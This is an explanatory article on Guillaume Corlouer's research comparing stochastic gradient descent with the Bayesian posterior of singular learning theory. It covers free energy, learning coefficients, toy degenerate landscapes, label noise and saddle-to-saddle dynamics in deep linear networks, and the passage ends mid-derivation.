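# Guillaume Corlouer on generalization and the statistical physics of learning

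## What do free energy, temperature and phase transitions mean for a neural network?

Guillaume Corlouer is an AI safety researcher who uses tools from statistical physics to study how neural networks learn through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly draws a small random batch of data, works out which change to the network's parameters would lower the error on that batch, and takes a short step in that direction. Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as data comes in. SLT has precise results about how well such a learner generalizes, meaning how well it does on data outside its training set. But hardly anyone trains large networks the Bayesian way, and Corlouer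 asks whether the Bayesian theory also describes SGD.

His training suits the question. In his CV, Corlouer (2025) lists master's degrees in theoretical physics and mathematics, and nearly two years of doctoral research that included algebraic geometry, which SLT is based on. He then earned a doctorate in informatics at the University of Sussex, with a thesis on information flow between regions of the human brain. In the summer of 2023 he was a fellow at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research programme in London, where he studied SGD on very small problems and gave a symposium talk, "The role of model degeneracy on the dynamics of SGD". He was an affiliate there in the first half of 2024. On his website, Corlouer mentions a later interest in using information theory to interpret networks.

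Corlouer's research on SGD appears in two works. In June 2024, he and Nicolas Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk published *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* on the Alignment Forum. They ran SGD on models with one or two parameters and compared the end points with the Bayesian prediction. Their list of future work included modelling SGD as a stochastic differential equation, an equation for motion with random kicks. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) did that for networks that only multiply matrices in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. By then Corlouer was affiliated with an organisation called Moirai, and the Pivotal fellowship, a programme for AI safety research, paid for the work.

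The 2024 post examines the hypothesis that the parameters SGD reaches after many steps on a degenerate loss landscape are distributed like the Bayesian posterior at low temperature.

### The posterior as a Boltzmann distribution

A network with d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss L(w) is the network's average error at w, and plotting it as a height above each point gives the loss landscape. SGD moves w downhill on this landscape, but noisily.

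The Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the whole space that expresses what it assumes before seeing data. Each setting w assigns some probability to each data point. Write L_n(w) for minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the n data points seen so far. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the density after seeing the data:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w))

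This formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, under which a system in contact with a heat bath at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The two expressions match when the energy is n·L_n(w) and T is 1. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, also matches the posterior to the equilibrium state and its normalizing constant to the partition function. The correspondence is mathematical, since a Bayesian posterior involves no heat.

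Free energy is the most useful concept to carry over from physics. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)) over that region. Of two regions, the one with the lower F holds more of the posterior, and the odds between them are the exponential of the difference in their free energies. A region can have a low F because its best parameters fit the data very well, or because parameters that fit tolerably fill a very large volume of it. SLT is largely about measuring that volume correctly.

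### Counting the good parameters

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in a region whose loss lies within ε of the region's minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it does so according to a law that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives for very general landscapes:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, making the tolerance c times larger multiplies the volume by c^λ (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024). A small λ means that many good parameters remain even under a strict tolerance.

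In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the bowl's width in each direction scales as √ε. Over d directions the volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2 and m is 1. Classical statistics assumes minima of this kind. The minima of neural networks are usually degenerate, meaning that the loss has zero curvature in some directions, which makes λ less than d/2.

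A network with two parameters illustrates both λ and m. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is always zero, so the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)². The loss is zero wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so the best parameters form a cross. A bowl-shaped loss in two parameters would have λ = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2. The cross also has m = 2, because two lines of perfect parameters meet at the origin and the corners between them hold extra volume. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of the area falls within a loss tolerance of 0.0001. For a single line of perfect parameters with the same λ, such as the one given by the loss w₁², the figure would be 1%. The logarithm in the volume law accounts for the difference.

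For harder landscapes, Watanabe uses a theorem of Hironaka, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change also stretches space, by a factor with its own powers h₁, h₂ and so on. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. Finding such coordinates for a real architecture is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for three-layer networks and reports that Aoyagi has obtained the learning coefficients of deep linear networks, the kind in Corlouer's second work.

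The free energy now follows in a couple of lines. Relative to the best parameters in its region, a setting with excess loss K has weight exp(−nK). That is close to 1 when K is well under 1/n and close to 0 when K is well over it. So the posterior behaves roughly as if it admitted everything within a tolerance of 1/n, and the region's total weight is about exp(−nL) times V(1/n), where L is now the lowest loss in the region. Take minus the logarithm:

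F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The formula omits terms that stay roughly constant as n grows, but these also matter.

### Two wells with the same loss

Corlouer and Macé built a landscape on which all this comes down to school calculus. Their model has one parameter and predicts y = Q(w)·x, with Q(w) = (w + 1.8)(w − 1.8)². The true y is pure noise with variance 1, so the right prediction is zero, and the model gets it exactly right at w = −1.8 and at w = +1.8. Up to constants, the landscape is

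l(w) = (w + 1.8)²·(w − 1.8)⁴

Near −1.8 the second factor is almost constant at 3.6⁴, about 168, and the loss looks like 168u², where u is the distance from the bottom. Near +1.8 it looks like 12.96u⁴. The left well is a steep bowl with λ = 1/2. The right well has zero curvature at the bottom and λ = 1/4. (The 2024 post uses a shorthand for λ that comes out at twice these values. The ordering of the wells is the same.)

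How does a Bayesian learner divide its belief between them? Assume a flat prior. The model's loss is half the squared error, so the posterior weight is exp(−n·l/2), with the loss on the sample replaced by its average. Integrating over the left well gives √(2π/168n), or about 0.193·n^(−1/2). The right well gives about 1.136·n^(−1/4). Divide, and the odds in favour of the flatter well are

5.9 · n^(1/4)

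That is roughly 19 to 1 after 100 samples and 59 to 1 after 10,000. Both wells fit the data perfectly, so the preference comes entirely from volume.

The free energy formula predicts the factor n^(1/4) from the difference in λ, but it drops constants such as the 5.9. At 100 samples n^(1/4) is only 3.2, so the dropped constant has a larger effect than the learning coefficient, and this remains true until about 1,200 samples. This matters for anyone using λ to predict which region has the lower free energy at a realistic n, even in a problem with one parameter.

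### From free energy to generalization

After n data points, the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the next one is the partition function for n + 1 points divided by the one for n. Taking minus logarithms and averaging shows that the expected loss on new data equals the expected free energy at n + 1 minus the expected free energy at n. In the formula for F, the first term contributes L to this difference, where L is the best loss the model can reach, and λ log n contributes about λ/n. The Bayesian generalization error, which is the expected loss in excess of L, is therefore about λ/n.

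For the double well that means 1/(4n), against 1/(2n) for an ordinary one-parameter model. At 100 samples the excess is 0.0025 instead of 0.005.

The result requires samples drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data, and n must be large. Watanabe also assumes a loss that is analytic (equal to its own power series) on a bounded parameter space, plus a technical bound on how much the log probabilities vary, which holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The prior must put weight on the best parameters, and the prediction must be Bayesian, meaning averaged over the entire posterior. SGD produces a single setting of the parameters, so the theorem does not establish λ/n for SGD. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introductory series of posts on SLT, treats the role of singularities in Bayesian generalization as proved and their relation to SGD as an open question.

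Even for a Bayesian, the model and prior that minimize free energy are not in general the ones that minimize generalization error, as Watanabe points out.

### When one region overtakes another

In the double well both regions fit equally well, and the flatter one pulls ahead slowly. Things get more dramatic when the simpler region also fits worse. Call the difference in loss ΔL and the difference in learning coefficient Δλ. The accurate region gains nΔL from its better fit and pays Δλ·log n for its complexity. With little data the simple region can hold most of the posterior even though its parameters are wrong, a case that Carroll works through in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. But n outgrows log n. The accurate region takes over when

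nΔL = Δλ · log n

Suppose ΔL is 0.01 and Δλ is 5. The two sides then balance near n = 4,170. At 4,000 samples the simple region is still favored by about 4 to 1. The accurate region is favored by about 19 to 1 at 4,500 samples and by more than 1,600 to 1 at 5,000. Increasing the sample by a quarter, from 4,000 to 5,000, moves most of the probability from the simple region to the accurate one.

This is a Bayesian phase transition. Similarly, water freezes when ice becomes the state with the lower free energy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps as the expected course of learning for singular models, which include neural networks. The sample size at which a jump occurs is less certain than the jump itself. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) includes the log log n and constant terms when comparing the regions' free energies.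 In the example above, a constant of 5 in favour of either region moves the switch by more than 500 samples.

Bayesian phase transitions happen as the number of samples grows, so it takes a separate argument to connect them to sudden drops in the loss during a training run, which happen as the number of SGD steps grows. Corlouer doesn't make that argument. Phase transitions are part of the theory he is testing, but none of his results depends on them.

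### Two things called temperature

Watanabe's general form of the posterior, φ(w)·exp(−β·n·L_n(w)), adds an inverse temperature β that multiplies the energy. Ordinary Bayesian inference has β = 1. As β goes to infinity, the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting parameters, which is maximum likelihood. Since β and n appear as a product, doubling the data has about the same effect as halving the temperature. This posterior temperature is the one Corlouer and Macé mean when they equate low temperature with the limit of large samples. Their post also uses free energy to explain what SLT predicts.

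The temperature in the 2026 paper comes from the training algorithm. The gradient on a random batch differs from the gradient on the whole data distribution, and that difference is the SGD noise. If Σ(w) is the covariance of the noise for a single data point, a batch of b points has covariance Σ(w)/b. Each step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η. For small η, Corlouer and colleagues approximate the resulting path by

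dw = −∇L(w) dt + √((η/b)·Σ(w)) dW

where dW stands for a random Gaussian kick. The ratio η/b sets how hard the kicks are, and they call it the temperature. This is the noise temperature. Unfortunately they also write it β, so a large β is cold in Watanabe's papers and hot in Corlouer's.

The posterior temperature and the noise temperature are easy to confuse. More data lowers the posterior temperature, while a smaller learning rate or a bigger batch lowers the noise temperature.

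SGD can be matched to a Bayesian posterior in the special case where the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. The equation for SGD then describes Langevin dynamics, the physicist's model of a particle that drifts downhill while molecules knock it about. If a stationary distribution exists, it is the Boltzmann distribution exp(−2L/(σ²·η/b)), which matches a flat-prior posterior, exp(−nL), when n = 2b/(ησ²). Corlouer and Macé ran several of their experiments with a learning rate η of 0.01 and a batch size b of 20. If the noise had unit variance everywhere, SGD at those settings would end up distributed like a posterior on 4,000 samples, regardless of how many samples it had used.

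Corlouer and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei with the general result that SGD approximates Bayesian inference under assumptions such as Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions and at all points, and a loss without degenerate directions. In neural networks, the noise varies with position and direction, and degenerate directions are very common. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) allow for some of this in *Almost Bayesian*, a more recent attempt to relate SGD to Bayesian inference. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable training settings, its local steady state (if it has one) is a posterior at a changed temperature, corrected for which parameters SGD can reach.

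Corlouer's own results with a Boltzmann distribution are narrower. The 2026 paper uses one to approximate where SGD ends up in a deep linear network when the training targets contain random errors. Without those errors, the same analysis predicts that the spread in where SGD ends up vanishes, whatever the noise temperature.

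## Does SGD end up where the free energy says it should?

If SGD noise had the same strength at every point and in every direction, runs would settle into a Boltzmann distribution and their end points would follow the free energy. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, let the strength differ between directions. They assumed Gaussian noise with a constant covariance C, steps small enough for a continuous-time equation, and a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. SGD then hovers around the minimum with a Gaussian spread. The posterior is Gaussian too, and the learning rate that brings the two closest together is

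η = 2bd / (n · Tr C)

Here b is the batch size, d the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and Tr C the noise variance for one data point, summed over all directions. Mandt and colleagues multiply each step by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C to sample from the exact posterior. The inverse exists only if every direction has some noise.

Degenerate minima violate the assumption about curvature, and in the toy models of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* they also violate the assumptions about noise.

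### The model and its noise

All of these models, including the double well, predict y = Q(w)·x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs x are standard Gaussian and the targets are pure Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the expected loss is ½Q² plus a constant. Corlouer and Macé drop the ½ and use l(w) = Q(w)² as the landscape, which lets them build whatever minima they like by choosing Q.

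For one data point the loss is ½(y − Qx)², and its gradient is

(Qx² − xy) · ∇Q

The data affect only the number in brackets. Every data point pushes along the same line, the direction of ∇Q, and they differ only in how hard they push and which way. The bracket has mean Q and variance 1 + 2Q², since x² has variance 2 and xy has variance 1. A batch of b points therefore has noise covariance

(1 + 2Q²) · ∇Q∇Qᵀ / b

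The Hessian of ½Q², the matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature, is ∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q. At a minimum Q is zero, so the second term vanishes and the noise covariance equals the Hessian divided by b. A direction with no curvature therefore has no noise, which is what Corlouer and Macé mean by "sticky".

They state the proportionality for a whole neighborhood of the minimum. This is correct to leading order with one parameter, but with two it generally fails, because the entries of the two matrices shrink at the same rates though with different constant factors. It also fails at the top of a barrier between two minima, where ∇Q is zero but Q is not, because the curvature there is negative and the noise is zero.

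### Crossing a barrier

The double well (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ has a steep well on the left and a degenerate one on the right. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima and ran each for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The barrier peaks at w = −0.6, so about a third of the runs began on the steep side. Almost all of these crossed to the degenerate side, and the fraction still on the steep side decayed exponentially.

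SGD favors the degenerate well, which also has the lower free energy, though SGD's distribution and the posterior have different shapes. But volume has little to do with why SGD ends up there. Corlouer and Macé suggest that a rare batch moves a run far from the bottom of a well, where the gradient is large, so the next step can carry it across the barrier.

A stability calculation supports this. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) gives the usual condition for SGD to converge, which is that the learning rate times the curvature must stay below 2. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. The steep well has a curvature of 168, which makes the product 1.68. (The post's formula for the batch gradient has an extra factor of 2, and if the code had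 it too, the product would be 3.36.) Even without that factor, the product exceeds 2 in about a quarter of batches, because the curvature on a batch scales with the average of x² over its 20 points.

The settings that allowed escape are consistent with this explanation. Runs escaped only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6, where the wells are at −w₀ and +w₀. If the other settings matched the main experiment, both thresholds correspond to nearly the same product, about 1.1 (or 2.2 with the extra factor). Moving the wells apart raises the barrier, which would trap a particle in a heat bath. It also makes the left well steeper, and in these experiments the steepness mattered more. Batch size had only a small effect.

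The continuous-time equation for this model predicts no escape. Every data point has zero gradient at the top of the barrier, so a continuous path has neither drift nor noise to carry it through. SGD crosses the barrier only because its steps have finite length and can jump over that point. Corlouer and Macé warn that a continuous approximation might miss important properties of SGD, and in this model it would miss the main result.

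They then made both wells degenerate, using the landscape (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴. The posterior again moves to the more degenerate well, at +w₀, as data accumulates. This time no run left the well at −w₀, with or without momentum (a variant of SGD that carries over part of the previous step). The bottom of that well has no curvature, so small displacements don't grow, and the noise fades as a run approaches the minimum. More runs ended at +w₀ than at −w₀, but only because more had started in the broader basin around +w₀.

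The formula from Mandt and colleagues also shows the difference. In the steep well of the first landscape, the noise variance for one data point is 168, so a learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a posterior on only about 24 data points. At the bottom of a degenerate well the variance is zero, and no finite number of data points corresponds to it. So SGD has no single temperature here, because its temperature is higher in steep places than in flat ones.

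### Moving along a valley

SGD can be held back even without barriers. Corlouer and Macé built two-parameter valleys whose floor is a line of perfect parameters. The origin is a more degenerate point on that line, and no barrier separates it from the other points.

One of these landscapes is (w₁² + w₂²)²·w₁², which is zero wherever w₁ = 0. Away from the origin it looks like w₂⁴·w₁², a valley with a parabolic cross-section that gets wider toward the origin. The gradient of the expected loss is zero all along the valley floor, yet 1,000 SGD runs that started at random points on the floor moved toward the origin. They slowed as they approached it, and after 5,000 steps their distribution still differed in shape from the posterior. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that with infinite time both distributions would concentrate entirely at the origin.

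On the floor, ∇Q is (w₂², 0), so the noise kicks a run sideways, up the wall. The wall slopes slightly toward the origin as well as back to the floor. Kicks to the left and right cancel, but both lead to a small movement toward the origin, and these add up. For small steps, the noise and the curvature balance so that w₁² averages η/(2b) all along the valley. The average change in w₂ per step is then

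−(η²/b) · w₂³

SGD moves toward the origin extremely slowly once it is close. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 needs about ten million steps to reach w₂ = 0.1. Momentum speeds this up, and the post's plots of distance from the origin come from runs with momentum.

Yang and colleagues solved a model of a similar valley, where the noise is stronger across the valley than along it. They found that the noise acts like an extra term in the loss that is lower where the valley is wider.

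The landscape (w₁² + w₂²)²·w₁⁴ has the same line of perfect parameters, but its cross-section is quartic, so the curvature at every point on the line is zero in all directions. The 1,000 SGD runs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, stayed spread out along the line, while the posterior concentrated around the origin as the number of samples grew.

According to the post, these runs also started on the line. A run that starts exactly there cannot move, because ∇Q and the gradient for every data point are zero. Runs that started to one side are better evidence. They came down to the line and stopped, and their distance from the origin then stayed constant.

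Corlouer and Macé allow that runs slightly off the line might eventually reach the origin, though they think it unlikely in practice. A reader of the post pointed to *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023), which studies sets of parameters that SGD can never leave once it has entered them. The paper shows that noise can pull SGD toward such a set if the kicks shrink in proportion to the distance from it. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% below where it started, and many such kicks drive it toward zero. Near the line in the quartic valley, the kicks do shrink in this way, and there is no curvature to push a run out. If w₂ is treated as fixed, the line is attractive by the paper's one-dimensional criterion, so the noise helps to trap these runs.

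### The role of label noise

In the parabolic valley, the process starts with the sideways kicks. On the valley floor Q is zero, so the bracket in the gradient reduces to −xy, where y is only random error in the targets. This error is called label noise, and its variance is the 1 in the factor 1 + 2Q².

Without label noise, the covariance would be 2Q²·∇Q∇Qᵀ/b, which is zero wherever Q is zero. SGD would stop at any point it reached on the line in the parabolic valley, as it does in the quartic one. So the contrast between the two experiments and the post's claim that SGD escapes along non-degenerate directions both depend on label noise. Corlouer and Macé kept the label noise variance at 1 throughout, so their experiments don't show this dependence.

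The point holds well beyond these models. In *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) give a short proof that SGD noise vanishes wherever the training loss is exactly zero. If the loss on each data point can't be negative, a total of zero means that each of these losses is at its minimum and has zero gradient. For linear regression with label noise of variance σ², they derive a noise covariance containing σ²/b times the Hessian, the same term that drives the dynamics in the parabolic valley.

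But noisy labels alone don't guarantee that SGD is still noisy at the end of training. A network large enough to memorize its training set, errors included, can reach zero training loss, where SGD's noise vanishes. Corlouer and Macé's models have one or two parameters and can't memorize 10,000 random targets, so the label noise keeps SGD noisy throughout training.

When label noise does persist, theory predicts the kind of drift they saw. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes how SGD first brings the training loss to zero, then moves among the zero-loss parameters toward a minimum of a second quantity. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharp minima. The penalty's strength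 depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of label noise.

In the simple case of the parabolic valley, the curvature at a point on the floor is w₂⁴, and SGD's average drift of −(η²/b)·w₂³ is a slow descent on that curvature. SGD moves toward the origin because the curvature is lowest there, while the posterior concentrates there because the volume is largest. Since the origin has both the lowest curvature and the lowest learning coefficient, this experiment can't show which of the two SGD favors.

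### What the posterior prefers in the two valleys

The learning coefficient λ determines how strongly the posterior should favor the origin. When the loss looks like w₁ to the power 2k₁ times w₂ to the power 2k₂, Corlouer and Macé's shorthand for λ is the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, which is double the true value. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the shorthand gives 1/2, while *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives 1/4. The shorthand doesn't apply at the origin of either valley, because the loss there isn't a product of powers of w₁ and w₂.

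Switching to polar coordinates, with w₁ = r·cos θ and w₂ = r·sin θ, fixes that. The parabolic valley becomes r⁶·cos²θ, and the change of coordinates stretches area by a factor of r. By Watanabe's rule, r contributes (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and cos θ contributes 1/2. So λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line, which makes the origin more degenerate, as the post says.

The quartic valley becomes r⁸·cos⁴θ. Now r contributes 2/8 and cos θ contributes 1/4, so the learning coefficient is 1/4 everywhere on the line, including the origin. Only the multiplicity m differs. It is 2 at the origin, where the two contributions tie, and 1 elsewhere. The post describes the origin of this valley as having a "higher local learning coefficient (i.e., it is more degenerate)", but the coefficient is the same there. Also, by the post's definition, more degenerate means a lower coefficient.

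By the free energy formula, the posterior weight of each region scales as (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ when the regions fit equally well. The table applies this to all four landscapes.

| Landscape | λ at the less favored minimum | λ at the favored minimum | Growth of the posterior odds | Where SGD went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | n^(1/4) | Favored well |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 | 1/6 | n^(1/12) | The well where it started |
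| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 (line) | 1/3 (origin) | n^(1/6) | Slowly toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 (line) | 1/4 (origin, m = 2) | log n | Nearest part of the line |

In the quartic valley, the posterior's preference for the origin grows only logarithmically. With a flat prior, the posterior density along the line falls off as 1/|w₂| away from the origin, so the stretch from 1 to 2 holds about as much weight as the stretch from 2 to 4. The peak at the origin has a width of roughly n^(−1/8), which is 0.34 for 5,000 samples and 0.18 for a million. SGD differs from the posterior here, since its runs show no preference for the origin. But the posterior's preference is weak, and SGD hasn't ended up at a minimum with a worse learning coefficient.

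The two wells with no curvature at the bottom are a better example of SGD not ending up where the free energy predicts, because their learning coefficients differ and SGD still stayed where it started. Even there, the odds favoring the well with the lower coefficient grow only as n^(1/12), so a hundred times more data raises them by a factor of about 1.5.

### From toy models to networks

Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that their models are far from real networks. The models have one or two parameters and are linear in the data, which is synthetic and Gaussian.

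Linearity in the data probably matters most, because it makes the gradients from all data points lie along the same line, so they all vanish when ∇Q = 0. In a real network, different data points have gradients in different directions. At a minimum of the loss, a direction is free of noise only if moving along it leaves the loss on every data point unchanged to first order.

The post notes that the conditions for the noise–Hessian relation in realistic models aren't precisely known. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured the relation in trained image classifiers. Within a fully connected layer, the noise variance along a direction grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error, the loss that Corlouer and Macé use, and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the usual loss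 for classifiers. They also derive an upper bound on the noise that is proportional to the curvature, assuming that no data point's loss curves downward near the minimum. Under that assumption, directions with zero curvature would be sticky in real networks too. The measurements can't confirm this, because Zhang, Yang and Tu fitted only the 1,000 directions with the most curvature and left out the degenerate ones for numerical stability.

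Corlouer and Macé also point out that developers typically stop training large language models before convergence, and that the critical points of large networks tend to be saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. In all four of their landscapes, they test what SGD does around a minimum.

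## What does SGD noise do while a network learns its features?

A network that starts with small weights spends much of its training near saddle points. Corlouer's second work, a 2026 paper with Semler and colleagues, follows SGD past these points in deep linear networks. The layers W₁ to W_L of such a network multiply into a single matrix W = W_L···W₁, so depth doesn't let it compute anything new. But depth does make the loss non-quadratic in the weights, so training is far more complicated than the function the network learns.

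### One mode at a time

The network learns to match a fixed matrix M, called the teacher. It trains on Gaussian inputs x with targets Mx, with or without label noise. A singular value decomposition splits M into modes, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s. An input along v should produce an output along u, scaled by s. Corlouer and colleagues treat each mode as a feature. Its amplitude w = uᵀWv starts near 0 and reaches s once the network has fully learned the mode.

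Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case for gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise. If the modes don't mix in the hidden layer, each has one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second, with w = ab and a loss of ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate b(s − w) and b at the rate a(s − w). When both weights start small, a = b is a reasonable approximation, and the amplitude follows

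dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

From a starting amplitude w₀, the solution is the logistic curve

w(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/w₀)

At first w grows exponentially at the rate 2s, but it starts so small that the curve looks flat. Most of the rise then happens quickly, and w levels off at s. Saxe and colleagues found that the curve also fits linear networks with small random initial weights, and roughly fits a nonlinear network on the same task.

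Stronger modes grow faster. The teacher in the 2026 experiments has three modes, with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. By the formula, if all three start at 0.001, they reach half their strength at times 3.5, 4.7 and 7.5. If they start at one millionth, the times are 6.9, 9.6 and 16.1. The bursts of growth last just as long from the smaller start, so smaller initial weights give longer plateaus. As the modes grow, the loss on clean data falls in steps, from 0.825 to 0.325, then 0.08, then zero.

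On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle point where some modes have their full strength and the others are at zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) give the initial weights a variance of width^(−γ). They show that wide networks start near a saddle point if γ is above 1 and near a global minimum if it is below 1. They also prove that, as the initial weights shrink toward zero, the network leaves the origin by learning a single mode. This happens with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers and with probability at least 1/2 for deeper networks.

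The rest of the sequence is a conjecture for general deep linear networks. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) describe the full sequence for two-layer networks with diagonal weight matrices in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving the sequence for the whole of training is still an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

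These results are for training without noise. Corlouer and colleagues add noise, using networks with 12×12 layers and γ = 3, which gives the initial weights a standard deviation of about 0.024.

### The noise along a mode

They model SGD with the Langevin equation given earlier and calculate its noise covariance Σ for deep linear networks. For one data point with input x and label noise ξ, the gradient differs from its average by the matrix

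(M − W)(xxᵀ − I) + ξxᵀ

multiplied by the layers above and below the one in question. The first term reflects the fact that a single input isn't representative of all inputs, and it shrinks as the network approaches the teacher. The label noise term doesn't shrink. Because of the multiplication by other layers, the kicks are also weak wherever the weights are small. The noise therefore varies by place and by direction.

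To get a separate equation for each mode, Corlouer and colleagues make two assumptions about the weights. Balanced weights means that adjacent layers carry each mode with equal strength. Aligned modes means that an input along one mode's v produces no output along another mode's u. They also assume Gaussian inputs with identity covariance and fresh data in every batch. The gradient then moves the amplitude at the rate

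μ = L(s − w)·w^(2(L−1)/L)

and the kicks have a variance per unit of time, called the diffusion, of

D = βL²(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w^(4(L−1)/L)

Here β is the noise temperature η/b and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The bracketed term has the same form as 1 + 2Q² in the 2024 toy models, except that the remaining error s − w replaces Q and the amount of label noise is adjustable.

For L = 2, μ is Saxe's 2w(s − w). Deeper networks leave the origin more slowly because more derivatives of the loss vanish there. At depth 4, the strongest mode takes about 15.5 units of time to grow from an amplitude of 0.001 to half its strength, compared with 3.5 at depth 2.

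### When the noise peaks

Without label noise, D is the product of (s − w)², which shrinks as w grows toward s, and a power of w, which grows. It peaks at w = s/2 for depth 2 and at w = 0.6s for depth 4. The noise along a mode is therefore strongest before the network has finished learning that mode, and Corlouer and colleagues propose using the peak to predict when the network will finish.

The two formulas above also give a simpler relation. With σ = 0,

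D = 2βμ²

The noise peaks when the network is learning the mode fastest. In this model, the peak gives no information beyond the speed of w. The noise is also weak. Over a time t at constant speed μ, the gradient moves w by μt and the noise adds a random displacement with standard deviation μ√(2βt). At the default learning rate of 0.005 and batch size of 1, the random part is about a tenth of the systematic part over one unit of time.

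Label noise changes this, because D no longer vanishes at w = s. For a given mode, D has a peak only if the label noise variance is below s²/4 at depth 2, or 2s²/15 at depth 4. With stronger noise, D keeps rising until w reaches s.

| Strength of the mode | Highest variance with a peak, depth 2 | Highest variance with a peak, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
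| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.021 |

Corlouer and colleagues test label noise with a variance of 0.1. At depth 4, only the strongest mode has a peak at that noise level, and the peak is a weak signal. In units of 16β, D reaches 0.096 at w = 0.7, dips to 0.0875 at w = 0.9 and rises to 0.1 when the network has learned the mode. The method would work best for strong features and clean labels.

In the experiments without label noise, Corlouer and colleagues ran SGD and simulated the Langevin equation with a time step of 0.0001. In both, the network learned the modes in order of strength, and the diffusion along each mode peaked before the network had learned it, as predicted. They measured the diffusion from the actual weights, without assuming balance or alignment, and it had much the same shape as the formula. Its maximum was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size,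 as the formula predicts. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to 24 didn't change the pattern.

The timing fits less well, since SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all three modes and the simulation took about 30. Corlouer and colleagues suggest that the noise changes only the speed of learning, but their model doesn't predict a change this large. In the one-mode equation with β = 0.005 and clean labels, noise slows the typical growth of w by at most half a percent. A difference in how the code scales the loss could explain most of the gap. Averaging the squared error over the 12 outputs, as common software does by default, makes the gradients one-sixth as large as halving the sum does. The paper's description of the loss as "mean-square-error" doesn't settle whether the code averaged it this way.

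### The drift that noise adds

Random kicks can also push an amplitude in a consistent direction. The amplitude w is the product of the weights a and b, so when a batch moves a and b together, the change in w includes the product of the two kicks. This product doesn't average to zero, and the push it produces is called the Itô drift.

For a two-layer network with one weight per layer, it takes only a few lines to calculate. The gradient for one data point is b·G with respect to a and a·G with respect to b, where the random factor G is the same in both and has variance 2(s − w)² + σ². The product of the two kicks therefore adds an average drift of

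β(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w

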